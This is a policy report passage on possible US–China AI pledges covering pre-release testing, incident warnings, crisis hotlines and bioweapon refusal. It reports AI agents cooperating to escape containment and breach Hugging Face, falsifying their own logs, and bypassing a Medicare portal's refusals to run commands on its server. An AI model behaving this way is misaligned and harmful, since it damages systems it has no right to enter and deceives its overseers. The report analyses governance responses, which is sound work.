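In the earlier calculation, testing alone left the United States 2 points ahead. Suppose that poorly contained tests have a 10% chance of causing a breach that does 20 points of harm. The expected harm is 2 points, which leaves the United States no better off than if neither country tested. Now suppose that containment takes away 1 point but cuts the chance of a breach to 1%. The expected harm falls to 0.2 points, and the United States comes out 0.8 points ahead. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that a testing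 pledge passes comfortably only if the tests are well contained.

Testing also brings gains that do not depend on whether Chinese companies test their models. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Brookings counted 150 of these organisations in 15 countries. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has been testing Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and the two have used the work to build a filter that catches dangerous nuclear questions. The July break-in harmed Hugging Face, but OpenAI learned from it that its models could cooperate to escape, and it learned this before anyone had deployed the experimental model.

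### What each country already does

The United States has capable testers but no power to make companies use them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, but any of them could stop. The June order added a secret test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not released the document, the measures or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

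China requires companies to register generative AI services with the internet regulator, and developers of large language models must pass a security assessment. Sheehan writes that this mandatory registration and testing did not dramatically slow innovation. But regulators first built the system to control what AI puts online, and they have since extended it to labels on AI-generated content and rules for companion chatbots. Asia Society found no Chinese body with a clear mandate to assess the most dangerous abilities. A network of institutes represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The network does not test models itself, but several of its members do. In July 2025, one member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI.

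A bilateral pledge to "test advanced models before release" would therefore change little, because China could point to its registration system and the United States to CAISI. The pledge would have to be more specific to make a difference. If it named hacking and biological weapons and required tests with safeguards off, China would probably have to do more new work, because its compulsory checks were created to address other concerns. The United States cannot honestly promise that American companies will test their models while its own order makes testing voluntary. It would need a law, or it could promise only to test any model that a company submits, which it already does.

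Sheehan and Brookings both think the two countries should test in parallel, each for its own reasons, and use talks to compare methods. Brookings would rule out any arrangement in which one side tests only because the other does. That fits a stand-alone pledge well. It also means the talks should not treat testing as a concession that China could trade for looser chip controls. Sheehan thinks such a trade would produce half-hearted tests.

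### When a few weeks matter

Trump gave the main argument against a long wait when he refused to sign an earlier draft of the executive order in May. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to PBS, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Estimates of the lead are uncertain, so the table below assumes three different ones. It shows how many days of each lead would remain after the order's 30-day wait, a shorter wait and a longer one, if American companies waited and Chinese companies did not.

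| Wait before release | Lead of 3 weeks | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 76 days | 351 days |
| 30 days | −9 days | 60 days | 335 days |
| 90 days | −69 days | 0 days | 275 days |

If American companies had a three-week lead, a 30-day wait would put them nine days behind. Every American release would come a month later than it might have, but that delay would not grow with each new model as long as companies kept training the next one while the government tested the last.

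The table also overstates the danger to national security, because it measures when the public gets a model. During the 30 days, the company can use the model in its own research, and the government's security agencies can examine it and prepare defences. A Chinese company that released first might win customers, but the United States would not have lost a month of military or scientific progress. Delays that stop training, as OpenAI's did in August, are more worrying, but companies can avoid most of them by building the containment before they start a test.

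Under a voluntary system, a developer that waits 30 days to have its model tested may also lose customers to an American competitor that does not. If the rule covered all American developers, they would release their models in roughly the same order, and only the delay relative to Chinese developers would matter. This is a reason for a government to make the promise instead of leaving it to companies.

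OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of the July agents soon. If it is right, leads will be short, and a delay before release will matter more. Early testing will also matter more, because defenders will have less time to fix flaws before others can exploit them. A testing pledge should therefore set a maximum wait, perhaps 30 days at first, and let the two governments shorten it if the race tightens. Companies could also start testing in the final weeks of training, so that much of the wait is over when the model is ready to release.

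## Warning the other side about AI incidents

Good containment makes a model less likely to break into someone else's computers, but break-ins will still happen sometimes. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had entered a Chinese company's servers instead, China would have seen an intrusion from American machines and had to guess whether an intelligence agency was behind it. A promise to warn the other side is meant for that situation.

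On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He did not explain how it would work. The best record of how such a warning is delivered comes from Australia, which received one from OpenAI that month.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

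In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting form. It read program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

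In November the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened.

| Stage | Date in Australia | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
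| The agency's staff find the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 8 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia could have acted. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then took another four weeks to email the Australian government, using an address meant for the public to report security flaws. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but the company had not yet formally told the government about the breach.

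The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox almost 36 hours after it arrived, and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

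Australia is an American ally, and the files were not sensitive. If the same agent had entered a Chinese government server, Beijing could have found the intrusion at any point in the 83 days before OpenAI's email. Washington might not have known about it, because OpenAI wrote directly to the foreign agency.

### From the company to the other capital

A warning between governments takes at least five steps. A company must notice the incident and report it to its own government, an official must decide that it is serious enough to warrant a warning, someone must send the message, and someone on the other side must read it and reply.

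Companies in both countries can miss what their agents do. In October 2026, a group of security researchers with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, gave this account and quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings, who said Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

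Even when a company notices an incident, the law may not require it to report it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which covers theft of a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so a company could argue that it did not have to report a similar case. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition and requires reports within about 72 hours. Both are state laws, but the incident channel belongs to the federal government.

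GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* says that China's official frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would still need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents.

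Other countries are no further along. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents and confirmed that none existed in 78 of 105 entries. Only two of Australia's 45 provisions on advanced AI covered incidents. In November, the country accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline.

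A deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to write by about 17 August, rather than writing on 10 September as it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the incident.

The official who receives a company's report then has to judge it, and may have little information. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that a threshold works only if its designers have settled who will hold which data at each stage. An official who hears only that "an agent accessed a website" cannot tell whether the agent read a public page or broke in. Neither government has said who would send a warning to the other side or who would answer one.

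### What should count as an incident

Specialists have suggested quite different thresholds for when the two countries should warn each other. The table applies four of them to three events, treating each as the whole rule. The first comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Triolo and Chan gave VOA examples of likely triggers, not full definitions. The last comes from an undated policy memo, *Incident reporting*, which would also give governments 48 hours to report.

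| Threshold | An agent reads private files on a foreign government portal | An accidental AI attack shuts a hospital for a day | Criminals steal a model but have not used it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS: danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No | Probably | Probably |
| Triolo: an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Yes | Yes | No |
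| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Memo: serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or over an hour's serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | Yes | Not yet |

Only Triolo's threshold covers a case like the Medicare portal, yet an agent quietly reading files on a government server is the kind of incident that looks most like espionage. If warnings are mainly meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, the threshold should depend partly on what the other side would see, which is hard to judge from damage alone.

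A workable rule might therefore have two triggers. A government would send a warning if an AI incident threatened serious harm in the other country, or if an AI system run from its own territory got past a barrier and into a computer there. The second trigger requires getting past a barrier because warnings about every odd visit by an agent would soon make the important ones easy to miss. OpenAI's agents also visited three other Australian sites, for example, and officials concluded that those visits were entirely normal.

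A government would still have to judge whether to warn the other side about a stolen model. The thief might use it against anyone, so the theft threatens serious harm in both countries, but the government may not know for weeks what the thief intends.

### The IAPS proposal

The most detailed design for a warning system is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, which IAPS published in mid-2026, after the Beijing summit. It proposes a voluntary line for AI incidents only, which would not commit either side to act on the messages it receives. The line would carry only technical facts about risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and loss of control. Accusations, intelligence and incidents that one side blames on the other would go through other channels.

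They want civilian agencies to run it because military contacts tend to break down first when relations worsen. They propose that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI, the government's testing body. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which already assesses AI models before release. The two sides would also exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the staff know each other and the procedure.

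The channel would be used in three tiers, which draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body set up by leading AI developers: the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, formal reports of particular incidents, and responses to those incidents. Elmgren and Koh call messages about an incident "notification" instead of "reporting", since "reporting" suggests that the recipient is a regulator. Separating the tiers is useful for a pledge because a government that holds back general safety research for fear of helping its rival can still agree to send notices of particular incidents.

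The proposal's weakness is that warnings are voluntary, so a government could join, send nothing for ten years and break no promise. Joining therefore requires almost nothing, and the proposal is closer to an agreement to set up a communication channel than to a pledge to warn. A pledge would need to specify when a government will send a message, even if nobody can enforce it.

Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building a channel anyway because it takes time. Triolo would put domestic reporting duties first. Elmgren and Koh have the better argument for a first step, since some incidents come to light without any legal duty to report them, as Tencent's did. But until companies have to report incidents, officials will often learn of them from the press, perhaps after the other side has.

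Elmgren later took the idea further with Sarah Godek in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which recommends a standing forum to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the talks the two countries' militaries hold on safety at sea, and would include industry and military officials as well as civilian experts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore had told Lim and Kok that the American proposal left out the private sector, and a forum like this would partly fix that.

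### A sample warning

Suppose an American company's test agent has broken into the server of a provincial statistics office in China. The message from Washington might read as follows.

> **AI incident notice, 14 March, 09:00 UTC.** On 11 March, an AI agent that a US company was testing entered a server of a provincial statistics office in your country without permission. No US government agency ordered or directed the entry. The company stopped the agent on 13 March at 22:00 UTC. The agent connected from the four network addresses attached. Any later traffic from them should not be attributed to this test, and we advise you to block them. The company's logs show that the agent read file names and about 200 tables, and show no changes or deletions. We have not checked the logs independently. The agent entered through a flaw in the server's search form. We have attached the details and ask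 you to keep them private until the software's maker has released a repair. Our technical contact is available now, and we will send an update by 16 March. This notice is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The next table shows what Washington gives away in each part and what it keeps.

| Part of the message | What China learns | What Washington keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| The test | An American company lost control of an agent | The names of the company and model, and the purpose of the test |
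| The network addresses | Which connections to block and look for in its own records | The rest of the company's network |
| The logs | What the agent probably read | The full logs and the agent's written reasoning |
| The flaw | How to repair this server, and how to enter others like it | How the agent found the flaw, and what else it can do |

The denial of government involvement is weak evidence, because a spy caught on a server would also blame a runaway agent. The network addresses and the flaw are harder to fake, because a real attacker who handed them over would be giving up his way in. China could also check them against its own records. The company's logs are less reliable than they look, since agents in the July case falsified some of theirs, so the message states where its account comes from.

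The flaw is the most sensitive part of the warning, because if American hospitals run the same software, Washington would be telling a rival how to break into them. It could ask the software's maker for a repair and give China only the addresses until the repair is ready, but the Chinese server would then stay vulnerable for longer. The decision is easier when the software is used only in China.

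The line about wrongdoing comes from the European code of practice, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code requires more detail than a first warning could contain. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety organisation, a report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, with updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, which Elmgren and Koh suggest as one basis for a template, could supply the headings for later messages.

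### If only one side warns

If Washington sends such messages and Beijing never does, the United States' losses from keeping the pledge come from its own messages. It would receive no Chinese warnings, but it does not receive them now.

Warning the other side can be embarrassing. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, embarrassed OpenAI when he expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and told reporters that the company had taken far too long. A government would face similar embarrassment if its rival published its warning as propaganda. Since most known incidents have come from American laboratories, most of the early warnings would also be American, even if both sides were honest.

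Legal liability is also a reason to leave the company's name out of the first message. Albanese said in September that the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. By November it was clear that the agent had broken no current law, and the federal police had opened no investigation. The government was planning new penalties, along with some protection for companies that report in time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A Chinese prosecutor might be more willing to bring charges in a similar case.

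The United States also gives away clues about what its models can do and where software is weak.

If the United States warns China about an AI incident, China is less likely to treat an accident as an attack. This is true even if China sends no warnings of its own, because China only has to read the message and give it some weight. Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. A warning with details the other side can check is at least a start, and it is far more believable if it arrives before that side has found the intruder.

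The sum from earlier in the report can show when a single warning is worth sending. Suppose the United States loses 3 points in embarrassment and clues by sending one, counting *c* and *g* together. If China noticed the intrusion and mistook it for an attack, its response would do 50 points of damage to the United States. A warning cuts the chance of that mistake from 10% to 2%, so it is worth 8% of 50, or 4 points, if China is certain to notice. If China has only an even chance of noticing, the warning is worth 2 points, and sending it leaves the United States 3 − 2 = 1 point worse off.

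With these invented figures, the United States should give a warning if China is at least 75% likely to notice the intrusion. If the agent had entered a power grid's control system and a mistaken response would do 200 points of harm, the break-even point would fall to about 19%. A promise to warn about intrusions into sensitive systems is therefore probably worth keeping even if China cheats, but a promise to disclose every minor intrusion may not be.

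If Washington always warns of accidents, Beijing may come to assume that any intrusion without a warning is deliberate. That assumption would be unsafe, because companies can take 54 days to notice what their agents have done. The two governments could reduce this risk by promising to warn within a fixed time of learning about an incident, and by stating in the text that the lack of a warning does not prove intent.

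### Older promises to warn

States have made promises like this before, usually after a disaster. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own plant, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force in October 1986. China and the United States both joined.

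The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It lists the facts to send, including the time, place, likely cause and expected path of the release. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the state where the accident happened judges whether the release is significant.

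That last provision may have allowed a government to stay silent in 2017, when stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. French experts traced it to a region between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that its plants were responsible, and no government reported an accident. The levels over most of Europe were harmless, so whoever released the material could have argued that the duty to report did not apply.

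If a government stays silent about a nuclear accident, its neighbours can still measure the radiation. An AI agent may leave little trace, and Australia's security agencies did not find the one in the Medicare portal until OpenAI told them. Fear of being caught helps the nuclear convention work, but that fear would be weaker for AI.

The International Health Regulations, which states revised in 2005 after China had been slow to report the respiratory disease SARS, are more exact. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports, and a government has 24 hours to give a first reply when the WHO asks about one.

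The hardest test of the regulations came when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a public notice from the city's health commission about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, a day late. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genome by then, but it did not become public until 11 January. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Police in Wuhan had also reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues.

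The deadlines did little about this because the problem arose in the early steps, where local officials had reasons to withhold bad news from their superiors. AI companies have similar reasons. A pledge between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness unless each government also protected engineers who report incidents.

Governments that warn promptly can also suffer for it. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant, and their government reported it on 24 November 2021. Within about two days Britain, the United States and the European Union had moved to restrict travel from southern Africa, and South Africa complained that others were punishing it for its scientific skill. The regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but cannot stop them.

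Washington could reduce this risk for Beijing on its own by promising not to publish a Chinese warning without Beijing's consent, and not to use one as grounds for new sanctions or prosecutions, unless it learned the same facts from another source.

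## Keeping a crisis line open and answered

A warning about an AI incident helps only if someone on the other side reads it. In most publicly documented US–China crises, Chinese officials ignored American calls or answered them late. A promise to keep a line open is still worthwhile for Washington because keeping its own end open takes few resources. The larger danger is that it comes to rely on Beijing to answer.

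### What a government has to do

A government that promises to keep a crisis line takes on four duties:

1. It provides equipment that works even when ordinary networks are down.
2. It keeps people on duty at all hours who can understand a message about AI.
3. It decides who may answer, and how much they may say without asking a superior.
4. It tests the line regularly with the other side.

Staff are probably the main running cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes a little over four full-time workers, or closer to six to cover holidays and illness. With one desk for an operator and another for an AI specialist, the line would employ about a dozen people. The rule on who may answer costs almost nothing, but the existing lines between Washington and Beijing have most often failed on this point.

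The two governments have so far promised each other only a channel. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent was still describing it as something to establish when he left for the Shenzhen summit. The channel does not appear in Reuters' account of his CNBC interview about the summit's achievements.

### The Washington–Moscow line

In the early 1960s, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its urgent messages home by commercial telegram. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that he prayed the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office without stopping to chat with a girl. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line.

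The line carried text between teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by wire, rather than calls on the red telephone usually shown in films. The designers wanted leaders to have time to read a message carefully before replying. Text also spared them from relying on an interpreter during a tense call. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would soon notice a fault.

The line proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. Leaders used the line again during the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours and over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in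 *Seatbelts for Speeders* that it has been used dozens of times. Ruhl warns that nobody can measure how much such lines help, because most of the messages are secret and we cannot know what would have happened without them.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange short messages in a fixed format around the clock, mostly about arms control treaties. The United States and Russia extended the centers' work to computer security incidents in 2013, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

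### Who called Beijing, and who answered

Washington and Beijing chose telephones for their crisis lines. In April 1998 their foreign ministers announced a secure line between the two presidents. In February 2008 the two militaries agreed on a defence telephone link, and they added video in 2015. A cybercrime hotline followed in 2016. The table lists the main public cases as Freeman and McFarland describe them.

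| Year | Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US Navy spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | Ambassador Joseph Prueher calls the Foreign Ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Americans ask for it back by radio | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
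| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, uses the defence link | His counterpart takes the call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley try their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin uses the defence link | The defence minister refuses the call |

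Accounts of the American calls after the 2001 collision differ. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, as they had in 1999. Freeman and McFarland write that the ambassador called a ministry, which eventually answered. These could be different calls, so both accounts may be right, but in either one the Americans reached nobody for at least half a day.

A government can leave a crisis line connected and still refuse to talk. The defence link was formally open in 2022 and 2023, but Elmgren and Koh argue that China made it unusable by cancelling other military talks over Pelosi's visit. After the balloon incident, the Chinese Defence Ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

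One success in six may understate how often Beijing answers, because a call that quietly prevented a crisis may still be secret. The successful call suggests that Beijing wants to listen when it fears an attack. In 2020 Chinese commanders thought the United States might be about to attack, and Milley could tell them whether it was. He reportedly promised to call ahead if the United States ever did attack.

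If an AI agent were still inside a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would face a similar choice, since the caller could help it limit the damage. An intrusion that ended weeks ago would be more like Belgrade, where the Americans also wanted to explain an accident, but the harm was done and Chinese leaders were angry. Washington should therefore expect a slower answer when its message is mainly an apology.

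### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese strategists see a drawback to hotlines that the R Street Institute omits when it argues that a hotline limits nobody. Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing regards crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" because it thinks they embolden the United States by making its risky military activity near China's coast seem safer. Chinese strategists also suspect that an agreed procedure for handling dangerous encounters would make those operations look legitimate.

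In the payoff test, this argument concerns *g*, the harm China suffers because it complied. Suppose China expects ten dangerous encounters with American forces over a decade, each with a 5% chance of turning into a fight that would do China 100 points of harm. The expected loss is 50 points. If Chinese officers answer calls, the chance falls to 2% and the expected loss to 20. The benefit *b* is 30, and *c* is 1 for the staff.

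Now suppose that the line makes Washington bolder and leads to five more encounters. At 2 points of harm each, they make *g* 10. The loss is 1 + 10 − 30 = −19, so China should still answer. But Chinese strategists could reply that an American patrol damages China even when nothing goes wrong. If each extra encounter did China another 4 points of harm, *g* would be 30 and the loss would be 1 + 30 − 30 = 1, so China would be better off not answering.

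The dispute therefore depends on how much China minds the patrols and how many more of them a line would encourage. The evidence on the second question is thin. Freeman and McFarland report the belief that a line encourages risk-taking, but give no case in which the United States took a risk because it had a line to Beijing. Leaving calls unanswered also puts China at risk, because an officer who ignores a call about a patrol will miss a genuine warning too.

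The objection is weaker for the AI accidents seen so far. OpenAI gained nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and no company is likely to run a riskier test because a diplomat can call Beijing afterwards. The objection is stronger for military AI, because a commander might give an autonomous hacking tool more freedom if he thought he could explain its mistakes. To limit that risk, the two governments could reserve the AI line for accidents and crimes, as Elmgren and Koh propose, and state that a message does not excuse a deliberate operation.

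Freeman and McFarland give reasons for the silence that have little to do with speeding. Chinese writers on strategy treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick conversation could waste. Chinese officials below the top leadership also have little authority to speak. One who talked directly to a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence, so everyone waits until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

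### When there are only minutes

A few AI incidents could be over before anyone answers the crisis line. In *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, American and Chinese experts considered an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. The government under attack might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University described a faster sequence, in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity and the other country takes the reaction for an attack. He proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

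Existing lines are far too slow for a fast-moving crisis. Elmgren and Koh note that the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Even a well-staffed line would probably be too slow if two automated systems were attacking each other within seconds, so both militaries need to set limits for those cases beforehand. Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggests one such limit, that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure.

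Other incidents leave more time. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, and the agent in Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks. A 12-hour delay like the one in 2001 would still have left time to block the attackers at Hugging Face on the second day, if OpenAI had known what its agents were doing.

Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that this condition is hard to meet. The nuclear centres work because each government owns the missiles it sends messages about. With AI, the company holds the information and may not have told anyone. The duty officer in Washington therefore needs a way to reach the security team of every major AI company at any hour, and the companies must be required to answer. Al-Sayed also worries that a line between governments could draw attention away from companies' responsibility for their own failures.

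### Designs for a political freeze

The AI line depends heavily on Bessent and He Lifeng. That gives it weight while both are in office and on good terms, but it could lapse if the administration changes, as the Geneva talks did, or along with the trade negotiation. Freeman and McFarland recommend that Washington appoint a nonpartisan coordinator for China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when presidents change. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI version of the American nuclear centre, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

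The record only partly supports Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian hosts. Military calls failed in 2022 and 2023, but in 1999 China's president would not take the call, and in 2001 its foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. Civilian staff would also have to wait for instructions unless their leaders had given them permission in advance to answer.

Text messages that can be acknowledged deal with that problem more directly. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's idea of a system that lets the recipient confirm a message without formally replying. A junior official could then reassure the sender without committing the government to anything. An automatic receipt proves only that a machine received the message, so the line should send one receipt when the text arrives and another when a person has read it.

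Routine use also helps, because if daily test messages stop, the other side learns that something is wrong before it needs the line. Godek and Elmgren found that US–China dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. None of this can force a government to keep taking part. Russia, for example, stopped sharing military information under a European agreement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

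A clause that includes these features might read as follows.

> Each side will staff the line at all hours. Its duty officer will confirm within 30 minutes that a person has read each message. Confirmation does not mean that the government accepts what the message says. The two sides will exchange a test message every day. Neither side will suspend the line over a dispute about another matter.

Beijing would find the 30 minutes hard to accept, but its leaders would have to give permission only once, in calm conditions. For incidents that touch nuclear command systems, the duty officer would also need instructions to wake someone senior. Sisson argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders.

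### If nobody picks up

If Washington keeps this clause and Beijing never answers, Washington pays for its dozen staff and still receives any messages Beijing chooses to send. The benefit of receiving those messages belongs in *b* because it does not depend on Beijing answering American ones. The value of having American calls answered belongs in *r*, the extra benefit when both sides comply, and Washington should not count on it. Because the costs are so low, the pledge is probably worth keeping even if Beijing uses the line only once in ten years.

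If China does not answer in a particular crisis, the caller's losses depend on the medium. If a telephone rings unanswered, the warning never arrives. A written message stays on the other side's machine, where a Chinese official who has no permission to reply can still read it and block the network addresses it lists. But the sender gives up secrets without learning whether they helped, loses time waiting, and may mistake silence for hostility when Chinese officials are only waiting for instructions.

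A line can do more damage if officials trust it too much. Suppose Washington loses 2 points a year by keeping a safeguard, such as cutting AI agents off from foreign networks during tests. The safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a crisis with a 50-point loss from 10% to 4%, which saves 3 points a year on average. Officials then get a crisis line and believe it will prevent 80% of crises. If they were right, the safeguard would save only 0.6 points, so they drop it. In fact Beijing rarely answers, and the line prevents only 10% of crises.

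| What Washington does | Cost of safeguard | Expected harm | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, no line | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Safeguard and line | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Line, no safeguard | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

These invented figures leave out the small cost of running the line. They show how a slightly helpful line can still leave a country worse off than no line if it makes officials less careful. Washington should therefore choose its safeguards on the assumption that nobody in Beijing will ever answer.

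The duty officer needs a similar rule. If no person has confirmed a message after 30 minutes, the officer could send the same text through the embassy in Beijing and the defence link, and ask a former official with Chinese contacts to tell those contacts about it. Unofficial contacts helped in 2020 by carrying China's fear of an attack to the Pentagon before Milley made his call. Meanwhile, the company should keep shutting down the agent without waiting for a reply.

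## Refusing to help non-state groups make biological weapons

Of the four pledges usually proposed, refusing to help terrorists and criminals make biological weapons depends least on the other side. A crisis line, for example, works only if someone in Beijing answers. If an American model refuses to help a terrorist, he loses that model's help whatever Chinese models do, although he may find help elsewhere.

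Neither government has published the "protocol" on non-state actors that Bessent mentioned, but a written pledge might read as follows.

> Each government will take effective measures to ensure that AI models which companies develop or offer from its territory do not give non-state actors meaningful help in making, acquiring or releasing biological weapons.

The help that matters is uplift, which is how much a model raises a user's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other help available. A model that repeats a school textbook gives almost no uplift.

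The pledge does not cover a government's own laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans states from making these weapons, and its history is a good reason to keep the two promises separate. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for Moscow to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 but secretly continued its own programme, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A promise about state laboratories can leave the honest side without a weapon that the other side still has, whereas the United States gives up no weapon by refusing to help terrorists.

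Negotiators would still have to settle how to treat a group that secretly takes money from a government. The pledge could borrow from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That phrase would probably cover such a group.

### What China would gain by cheating

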